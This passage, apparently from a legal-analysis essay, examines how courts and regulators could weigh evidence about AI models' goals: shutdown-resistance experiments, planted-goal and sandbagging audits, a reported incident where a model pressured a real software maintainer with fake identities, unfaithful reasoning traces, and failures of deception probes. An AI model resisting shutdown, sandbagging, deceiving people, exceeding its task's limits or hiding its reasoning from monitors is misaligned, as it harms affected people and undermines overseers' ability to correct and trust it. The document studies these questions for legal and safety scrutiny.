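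A steadier method, which averages the judge's likely scores, gave 5.88%. A second model, retrained on factual questions about subjects such as manure and stool samples, had a rate of 4.52%. Earlier researchers had found a rate of about 4% in a model retrained on deliberately bad code. Harmless retraining can have a similar effect, so a rate like that is weak evidence that the bad code gave the model a bad goal. The experiments don't show why harmless retraining has this effect, and they used one small model and eight questions, so larger models may behave differently.

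A tribunal should ask exactly what the expert counted to get a misalignment rate, much as it would for the percentages of "importance" in the Trivago case. It should also ask what rate the same scoring gives for a model that nobody suspects of misalignment.

Some researchers object that demands for better evidence delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that a regulator may sometimes have to act on weak evidence, but they criticise people who describe weak evidence as strong.

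### The dispute over shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether AI models would let someone switch them off. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and answered further problems 88% to 95% of the time.

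The models may have been trying to preserve themselves. But they may instead have been following the instruction to finish the maths, because the researchers hadn't said which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate these explanations in a similar set-up, running each version 1,000 times on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*).

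| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| A notice may appear, and the model must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| The model should shut down after it has finished the maths | 100% |

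The 7% looks worse than it is because the researchers counted everything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, whereas Palisade counted only models that avoided the shutdown. When given the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 trials.

The version that threatened to wipe the model is the most informative. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when the threat to it was greater, but Gemini did not resist at all in this version. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, although it could not rule out a mild preference for survival. The models may also have detected that the threat wasn't real.

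Palisade's researchers accept most of this. They say they never claimed the models had a survival drive, and they also think the models were mainly trying to finish the task. But they point out that clear instructions did not always work. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Even when the researchers told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over "literally any other", it resisted in 2% of trials.

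They also argue that anyone who tries enough wordings can find one that removes or produces almost any behaviour. The number of wordings a researcher tried before getting a striking result is therefore part of the evidence. Palisade's researchers say they found their wording on about the second attempt. Outsiders can't easily check this, so researchers have good reason to record their plans before they begin.

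A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post thought the explanation was less reassuring than it sounded. He argued that staying switched on is useful for almost any task, as are many other things people would not want a model to do. In his view, a model that resists shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One reply was that working round an obstacle to the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is evidence only of the first. The two sides mostly agree about what the models did but disagree about how alarming it is.

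Thorstad is also cautious about drawing large conclusions. The experiment involved one task with nothing serious at stake, and once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts a catastrophe from these results, but it would matter much less to a regulator deciding what to do about that one model.

### Planted-goal audits

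Nobody knows the right answer in the shutdown dispute, so nobody can say how reliable the investigators' methods are. A planted-goal audit avoids this problem. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and other investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count the investigators' mistakes.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran the best-known early audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. The team gave their model invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and not to disclose that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors in the documents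 that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models, not just specific habits.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, studied the model's internal workings and tried to provoke the model into revealing the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal. A regulator who can only use a company's public chatbot is in much the same position. Because only one team worked under this restriction, its failure shows that the task is difficult but does not show that it is impossible.

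Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reported that an agent with tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model found the same hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. One such agent's failure to find a hidden goal is therefore poor evidence that the model does not have one.

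*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The investigating agent did best with tools that used other AI models to generate varied questions. These tools need no access to the internal workings of the model being investigated, so the result is more encouraging for outside investigators than the fourth team's failure in 2025. But the results depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. It was easier to detect in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour itself, and extra training against confessing made it harder to detect.

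These success rates come from models that did have something to hide, so they don't show how often an investigator would accuse an innocent model, which a court would also want to know. To measure false alarms, the organisers have to include innocent models without telling the investigators which ones they are. They also need many innocent models, because an investigator who correctly clears ten out of ten might still wrongly accuse up to about 26% in the long run, at 95% confidence.

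For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners had one team prepare five models, some that deliberately did badly on certain tests and some that did not. A second team could not reliably tell them apart. Conversation alone failed because the deliberately underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training these models on even one correct answer brought out their hidden ability, but some of the other models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

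Success in these audits may not carry over to goals that a model picked up in ordinary training, partly because planted goals leave unusually good clues. Marks and colleagues' model had been trained on documents about the errors it exploited, and an investigator could search for those documents. If the airline's chatbot learned to put passengers off with excuses because thousands of satisfied customers had rated it highly, no document would describe that goal.

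Planted goals are also easier to recognise once found, because somebody wrote them down in advance and the organisers of the audit can tell investigators whether they have the right answer. Nobody can do this in a real case, where the goal arose in training and might be a loose collection of tendencies that appear only in some situations. Two competent investigators might describe such a goal differently without either being wrong.

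Investigators in an audit usually know or strongly suspect that there is something to find, so they keep looking. A regulator examining a commercial model has no such assurance, and may stop too early or mistake random variation for a goal.

Some real goals might be easier to find than planted ones, however. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its goal secret, whereas a chatbot that has drifted into flattery may flatter people openly. The AuditBench results suggest that a method's success rate on goals planted in one way can't be assumed to hold even for goals planted in another. An expert who cites a success rate in court should therefore have to explain why the model in dispute resembles the models in the audit.

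### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026, an AI model's actions during a test affected real people, and investigators had to explain them afterwards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that the institute set for seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In ten runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations outside the challenge. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

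The institute thought the model was trying to complete the challenge, a goal the institute itself had set. The incident is therefore poor evidence of a hidden goal. The model's choice of means still needed explaining, and the most innocent explanation was a mistake. During the run, Mythos 5 had treated the people it targeted as invented characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

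After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Missing information is unlikely to explain the attack, since the model continued after receiving the information and could state what followed from it. The attack also seems to have been a means to some other goal, because a direct prohibition usually stopped it. With only 25 trials, the true rate of attacks despite the prohibition could be from about 3% to 31%.

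The replays can't show what the model would do if it were certain that its target was real, because they were simulations and it may have recognised them as such. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. Some of the comparison with other models also depended on which question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in only three.

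A faulty challenge was another possible explanation. UK AISI found that some runs had wrongly led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The institute and Anthropic described the conduct differently. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly persuades itself that its approach is acceptable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) refers to unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic also called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

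Anyone who reads the record can see that the identities were false. Whether the model was dishonest in the ordinary sense depends partly on whether it believed the maintainer was a real person, which is much harder to establish. Motivated reasoning is a proposed cause of the behaviour, so claiming it requires evidence at the third level, and the researchers sensibly call it a hypothesis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the company also disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested.

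### A checklist for regulators

Before relying on a behavioural study, a regulator should ask for a definition of the behaviour precise enough that two people using it would count the same number of cases.

1. **Repeated trials.** The study should report every run, including the dull ones, and the exact scoring rule. If an AI model did the scoring, people should have checked a sample. The number of trials limits what a clean result can show. No failures in 1,000 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests.

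2. **Controlled changes to one factor.** The investigator should use matched requests that differ only in something that matters under the suspected goal. For the airline's chatbot, she could send the same complaint with and without a mention of the €250 rule. The UK institute's replays added facts in random combinations, so they show the effect of more information better than the effect of any single fact. If the claim is that some training gave the model its goal, the study also needs a similar model with harmless training.

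3. **Rival explanations tested.** The checklist by Gupta and colleagues asks researchers to write down two to five other explanations and report which of them survive. Common ones are unclear instructions, role-play, confusion and a general loss of ability after retraining. Test recognition belongs on the list too. A study that leaves one of these standing may still prove what the model did, but it hasn't proved the goal.

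4. **Predictions made in advance.** The investigator should write down what each possible goal predicts in a situation that nobody has yet tried, and lodge the prediction with someone else before running the test. If she thinks that the chatbot wants to end complaints cheaply, she might predict that passengers who seem not to know the rules will get at least €100 less on average. She should also say how many other set-ups she tried.

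5. **Replication by someone independent.** Another team should repeat the experiment on the same version of the model, with its own wording and its own scoring. In the shutdown dispute, a second team confirmed that models resisted but found a much less dramatic explanation. Google DeepMind was partly testing its own product, so a team with no stake in the result would have been better still. The UK institute shared its transcripts with METR, an outside evaluation organisation, for an independent review. A replication also requires the old model to be available, and a developer may have replaced it by the time anyone asks.

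## A model's own words and internal workings as evidence

A language model will answer if asked why it did something, whereas nobody could ask Trivago's ranking program why it had put a more expensive hotel offer on top. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators who have a model's weights can also measure its internal activity as it runs, or alter that activity and see what the model does. Courts have very little experience with any of this evidence.

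### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer or action. If a travel assistant writes in its trace that one hotel pays a higher commission, then recommends that hotel, the trace suggests that the commission drove the recommendation. The strength of this evidence depends on how often traces mention what really drove the answer.

To test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful, researchers usually plant a hint and check whether the trace acknowledges it when the hint changes the model's answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or apparently leaked information about the grading. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Yanda Chen and colleagues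 at Anthropic had found lower rates with the same kinds of hint, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

The percentages depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the information in their answers. But answers may mention the hint less often simply because they are shorter, and a model can mention a hint in its trace without saying that the hint determined its answer. Still, an investigator needs the trace itself, and many companies show users only a summary.

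A trace that mentions the commission is usually much stronger evidence than a trace that doesn't. Suppose an unbiased travel assistant gives commission as its reason in 2% of traces, perhaps because it has misread its task. The likelihood ratios then depend on how often a biased assistant gives that reason.

| Share of a biased assistant's traces that mention the commission | 2% | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
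| Likelihood ratio of an incriminating trace, in favour of bias | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean trace, in favour of no bias | 1 | 1.6 | 9.8 |

If a biased assistant mentions its bias in 40% of its traces, one clean trace is weak evidence that an assistant is unbiased, but ten would be strong evidence, because a biased assistant would produce ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the omissions are random, which they may not be. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for using hints, the models learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. An investigator could read thousands of traces from such a model and learn almost nothing.

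A developer can also accidentally train a model to leave its intentions out of its trace. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report that when they penalised a model for writing in its trace that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Before a tribunal gives any weight to the absence of incriminating statements in a model's traces, it should ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the model for what its traces contained.

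Traces are more informative about complicated behaviour than about simple behaviour. Researchers at METR gave models hints that they could exploit only by working through them in writing, and found that the traces almost always revealed when the models had used them. A preference for high commissions is simple enough that a model can act on it without writing out any reasoning. A plan to hide that preference from auditors for a month would be harder to carry out without notes, though more capable models can probably do more without them.

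Even an incriminating trace may be wrong about the cause. The investigator can check by rerunning the assistant without the commission in its data, or by deleting the sentence about commission from the trace and letting the model continue. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran similar tests on Claude models in 2023, cutting traces short or inserting mistakes, and found that answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

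### Asking a model about its aims

An investigator can also ask the model what it is trying to do. The answer looks like testimony, because the model speaks in the first person, responds to follow-up questions and sometimes corrects itself. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) borrows a distinction between an informant, whose sincerity matters, and a mere source, such as a thermometer, which only has to be accurate. He argues that people treat AI models as informants on most subjects, since people argue with the models and get annoyed when the models are evasive.

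Petruzella writes about whether models have inner experiences, but a problem he calls the "credibility trap" also affects statements about aims. Suppose an airline trains its chatbot to say that it only wants to help passengers. The chatbot will say so whether or not it has also learned to hold down payouts, so the statement isn't evidence either way. The same problem would arise if the airline trained it to confess or to say that it isn't sure.

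A chatbot's answer also depends on how the question is worded. A chatbot that agrees it tries to keep payouts low may also agree, in a fresh conversation, that it tries to get passengers everything they are owed. Role-play makes such answers even less reliable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models in a single sentence that they were staunch conspiracy theorists, and the models then asserted that the Moon landing was staged. A chatbot might likewise claim a secret loyalty because the user's questions read like the opening of a thriller.

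Self-reports still have some value despite these weaknesses. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give particular weights to the features of flats, holidays and other options, then asked them how much each feature counted. They report that the models' answers were fairly accurate, which they could check because they had chosen the weights. Petruzella objects to dismissing a whole class of statements without examining them, and a tribunal could reasonably take the same view. It can treat the model partly as an instrument and test how accurate its self-reports are where somebody knows the truth.

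An investigator can also ask a model the same question a thousand times in different words, which no human witness would tolerate. An answer that changes with the wording deserves little weight, but even a consistent answer may be a product of training, so the investigator needs other evidence to check it against. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok got it to disclose an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The disclosure became convincing when a senior engineer at xAI confirmed that an employee had added the instruction. Grok could repeat the instruction because it was in its prompt, but a model has no comparable text to consult about a goal it picked up in training.

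### Deception probes and their stress tests

Internal measurements might seem to avoid the problem of sincerity. As a model processes text, it produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. To build a deception probe, researchers collect activations from answers they have labelled honest or deceptive, then fit a formula, often a weighted sum, that separates the two groups.

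In an early study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary chat. Gupta and colleagues then ran two of that study's probes on text that was false or sounded deceptive but wasn't meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of answers in which the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. They flagged under 36% of answers that merely translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of answers and the other flagged 4%.

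Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes and models might do better. They also scored whole answers, although one of the probes had been trained on only part of each answer. Even so, a probe that can't distinguish lies from dialogue in a play isn't measuring an intention to deceive.

Such probes seem to vary in what they measure instead. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, and every one failed at least one of three tests designed to separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, they told a model to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that scores "(13)" as the lie is probably responding to disobedience. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that some probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even while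 the model was processing text that made no relevant claim, so they were apparently detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues also built a probe that passed all three tests, so better training data can help.

Researchers mostly train and test probes on lies they told the model to tell, and this is the most serious problem for a claim about a hidden goal. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector for a large Llama model scored 0.98 overall (0.5 would be guessing), but about 96% of the deceptive answers in the test came from models instructed to deceive. On the deceptive answers that nobody had asked for, one version of the detector scored 0.72 and another 0.53. A claimant who alleges that a chatbot learned to mislead passengers is alleging this uninstructed kind of deception.

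### Correlates and causes

Suppose a probe reliably activated whenever the airline's chatbot offered a voucher to somebody owed €250. This would show that the pattern it detects occurs together with the behaviour. The pattern might cause the low offers, but it might equally represent the passenger's ignorance of the rules, or the fact that the conversation is about money.

To show that the pattern is a cause, an investigator has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. She could remove it from the model's activations (researchers call this ablation) while the chatbot handles the same complaints. If the chatbot then offers €250 and still answers questions about luggage as well as before, the pattern probably helps to produce the low offers. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this type by Andy Arditi and others, who found a pattern involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing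 it made several models stop refusing but barely changed their general abilities.

Adding a pattern to a model's internal activity proves less than removing one. If an investigator makes a chatbot stingy by boosting a pattern, that shows the pattern can cause stinginess, but not that it was at work in the disputed conversations. A failed attempt to steer the model doesn't refute a probe's findings either, because a pattern can predict behaviour without controlling it.

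Some methods also produce convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain. Gupta and colleagues mention research in which interpretability methods "explained" networks with random weights, so an expert should run the same analysis on a random network too. Even a clean result reaches only the causal level of evidence for the behaviour she tested. It identifies part of the mechanism behind the low vouchers, but it does not show that the chatbot pursues low payouts everywhere or that anyone at the airline wanted it to.

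### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In US federal courts, judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. The party calling the expert must show that her testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that judges can use to assess reliability. The table applies them to a deception probe that a claimant offers as proof that the airline's chatbot lied to passengers.

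| Daubert factor | Deception probe in the airline case |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, but mostly on lies that researchers had ordered. The expert would need tests on this chatbot and on complaints like these. |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | About 1% false alarms on ordinary chat and 87% or more on sarcasm. Nobody knows the rate for airline complaints until somebody measures it. |
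| Has it been through peer review and publication? | The general technique has, and so has criticism of it by Gupta and colleagues. That doesn't validate the particular probe. |
| Do standards control how experts use it? | Not generally accepted ones. Researchers differ on which words to score and how to combine the scores. |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | They accept that probes can extract information from a model. Many doubt that probes reliably detect lies, and von Klinski and colleagues call current ones "far from reliable". |

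The error rate is likely to cause the most trouble, even if the expert shows that it is low. Suppose one in 1,000 of the chatbot's replies is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million replies, it would flag 950 deceptive ones and about 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

The factors are flexible, and judges often apply them less strictly when there is no jury to protect. But a federal judge would probably still refuse to admit this probe as proof that the chatbot lied. The claimant would do better with an expert who had sent the chatbot matched complaints. That method is easy to test and repeat, has a sampling error that is simple to calculate, and doesn't depend on what the chatbot believes. The expert could then use the probe to choose which conversations to examine, and leave it out of her conclusions.

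### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers AI output that an expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the output without an expert. For example, a claimant might ask an AI model to read a million of the airline's chat logs, then call a clerk to testify that the model found systematic cheating. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output.

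Rule 707 is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and took comments until February 2026. In May 2026 it revised the draft but decided not to publish the new version yet. The revision covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence because most commentators thought the old term was too broad. It also requires advance notice to the other side and, in all but exceptional circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

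The draft note to the revised rule advises judges to exclude a system's output, including an AI model's, in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and show, for instance through validation studies, that the error rate is low. Judges would also ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the other side had access to it.

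Commenters disagree about whether courts need the rule. One witness searched for cases in which a party offered a generative model's conclusions without an expert, and had found none by January 2026 (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee scheduled a symposium on the question for October 2026, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

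The rule might not apply to a chatbot's statement about its own aims anyway. It covers output that would be expert evidence if a person gave it, and "I try to keep payouts low" sounds more like an admission than an expert opinion.

### The same report in other courts

An Australian judge would be more likely to admit the probe report. Under section 79 of the *Evidence Act 1995*, an expert may give an opinion that is wholly or substantially based on specialised knowledge from her training, study or experience. She must explain how that knowledge leads to her opinion, but the section has no separate reliability test like Rule 702's. The judge can still exclude the report if the danger that it will mislead, confuse or waste time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Otherwise the two sides would argue about its weight, as they did about the economist's theory in the Trivago case.

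In England, a party to a civil case needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court allows only what it reasonably needs to resolve the case. English judges also look for a reliable body of knowledge behind the expert's opinion, a requirement that the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish appeal. The airline could argue that research on deception probes doesn't yet meet that requirement. A judge might agree, or might admit the report but give it little weight.

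The EU's General Court has no comparable filter. It assesses evidence freely on its credibility, which depends partly on who produced it, for whom and in what circumstances. The probe report could therefore go into the file with the other evidence. Because the court considers the evidence as a whole, a weak probe result might add a little to a strong set of emails, but it could hardly support a firm conviction on its own.

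Much of the difference comes from who decides the facts. American judges screen experts partly because jurors may give too much weight to a machine that is said to detect lies. In the other three systems, professional judges usually decide such cases, and they can read a report and then disregard it.

### Holding a model's words against its provider

A claimant who relies on something a chatbot wrote may have to prove both that the chatbot wrote it and that it is true. Proving that the chatbot wrote it depends mostly on records. Somebody can forge a screenshot or crop out the message that told the chatbot to play a villain, so the claimant should produce the whole conversation, with the date, the model version and, if she can get them, the company's instructions to the chatbot.

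To authenticate a record in a US court, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. One way to provide it, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to show that a process or system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The two are easy to confuse with a chatbot. The airline's logging system may record perfectly that the chatbot wrote "I try to keep payouts low", but the accuracy of the log is not evidence that the chatbot does try to keep them low.

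Often the claimant doesn't need the model's words to be true, because her complaint is that they were false. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate him, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had to prove what the chatbot told him and that he had reasonably relied on it, but he didn't have to prove anything about its goal.

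American hearsay law covers statements by a "person", so it probably doesn't apply when the claimant offers the chatbot's statement as proof of its aims. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a proposal by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. He points out that at present no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Furman is more doubtful about using hearsay law for this, because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

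Bellin's proposal could help the claimant. Under existing rules, she can use a company's own statements against it, as well as its employees' statements about their work. If courts treated a chatbot as a speaker, she could argue that it speaks for the airline that put it on its website. A judge might accept that argument, at least for statements about fares and refunds, which the chatbot is there to make.

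Admitting the statement as evidence would not make it convincing. An employee who says that managers told her to hold down payouts was presumably there when they did. The chatbot was not there when engineers chose its rewards, and its statement about them may reflect only its instructions and training text. If the statement matches an internal document, the document is better evidence.

If the airline's staff read hundreds of traces about keeping payouts low and did nothing, the claimant may do better to offer those traces as proof that the company had been warned. They can serve as that proof even if they were wrong about why the chatbot made its offers, because it only matters that somebody at the airline read them.

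## Missing evidence, presumptions and duties to disclose

The reasoning traces from the airline's chatbot help a claimant only if she can get them. The airline or its supplier holds them, along with the model, the logs and the records of what engineers rewarded in training. Without this evidence, the judge may well be unable to decide whether the chatbot holds down payouts, and the side with the burden of proof then loses.

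A court can also split the burden by requiring one side to produce evidence while leaving the other to persuade the judge. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) points out that in medical malpractice cases, courts can require whoever controls the evidence, or should control it, to produce it. Most legal responses to missing evidence work similarly, though a few go much further.

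### Adverse inference

The mildest response to missing evidence leaves the burden of proof where it is and lets the court draw a conclusion from the absence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. Because the goldsmith did not produce the stones, the judge told the jury to presume that they were of the finest quality. This adverse inference settled only the value of the stones. The boy had already proved that the jewel existed and that the goldsmith's shop had taken it.

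Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. If the party was only careless, the judge can order no more than is needed to repair the damage to the other side's case.

The reason the training records were lost matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the airline rewarded its chatbot for low payouts, then learns that the records are gone.

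| How the records disappeared | Chance of this if the airline has something to hide | Chance if it doesn't | Chance that it rewarded low payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine deletion, before any dispute | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| Deliberate deletion, after the claim arrived | 30% | 1% | 88% |

Routine deletion barely changes the judge's mind, because innocent companies clear out old files too.

Two federal judges responded differently to Google's failure to keep internal chats. For years, many Google employees used chats that disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody chose to keep them. In a case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato let the jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company in December 2023. In the federal government's search case, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the practice but declined to punish Google for it, and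 he had enough other evidence to rule against the company anyway.

Australian judges can infer that a missing witness would not have helped the party who failed to call him. The inference makes it easier to accept a conclusion that the other evidence already supports, but it cannot fill a gap in that evidence. Trivago's failure to call a witness mattered mostly because the regulator had already built a case from the data.

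An adverse inference about an AI model may also fail to prove the particular goal that the claimant alleges, because the lost record might have been embarrassing for another reason. There may be no lost record if nobody logged the behaviour or kept the old version of the model, and a company can't be blamed for lacking records it had no duty to create or keep. Proposals for California that accompany the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* would partly close this gap by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence of each one for five years.

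### What a complaint must say in California

An adverse inference does not help a claimant whose case ends before discovery. This is a particular risk in cases about pricing algorithms, because the evidence of an agreement may be inside the software or in the supplier's contracts.

Suppose twenty hotels in Los Angeles buy the same pricing program and their prices then rise together. The hotels may have agreed to let the program keep prices high, or each may have bought it independently because it was good. Some courts dismissed complaints alleging such an agreement unless they included facts that tended to exclude independent action. A claimant could rarely allege those facts without documents she hoped to obtain through the lawsuit.

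California changed this with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A complaint under the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, now only has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The rule covers all complaints under the act, not just those about software.

AB 325 also prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing someone into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data, so it doesn't cover a hotel site that secretly biases its own ranking.

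The claimant still has to prove the agreement at trial. But discovery is expensive, so some innocent companies will probably settle cases that courts would previously have dismissed. The change may matter less in federal courts, which apply their own rules on what a complaint must contain.

### Evidence for advertising claims

A company that makes factual claims in its advertising takes on a heavier duty in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission has long held that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. An advertiser that had no such basis when it made the claim has deceived people, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

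How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on factors including the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that says "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. In court, the advertiser must identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC must then prove that this evidence was inadequate.

The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in its case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained to classify academic writing, and that an independent test on general text found it 53% accurate, little better than chance. The settlement, which the FTC finalized in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the accuracy of such tools without competent and reliable evidence.

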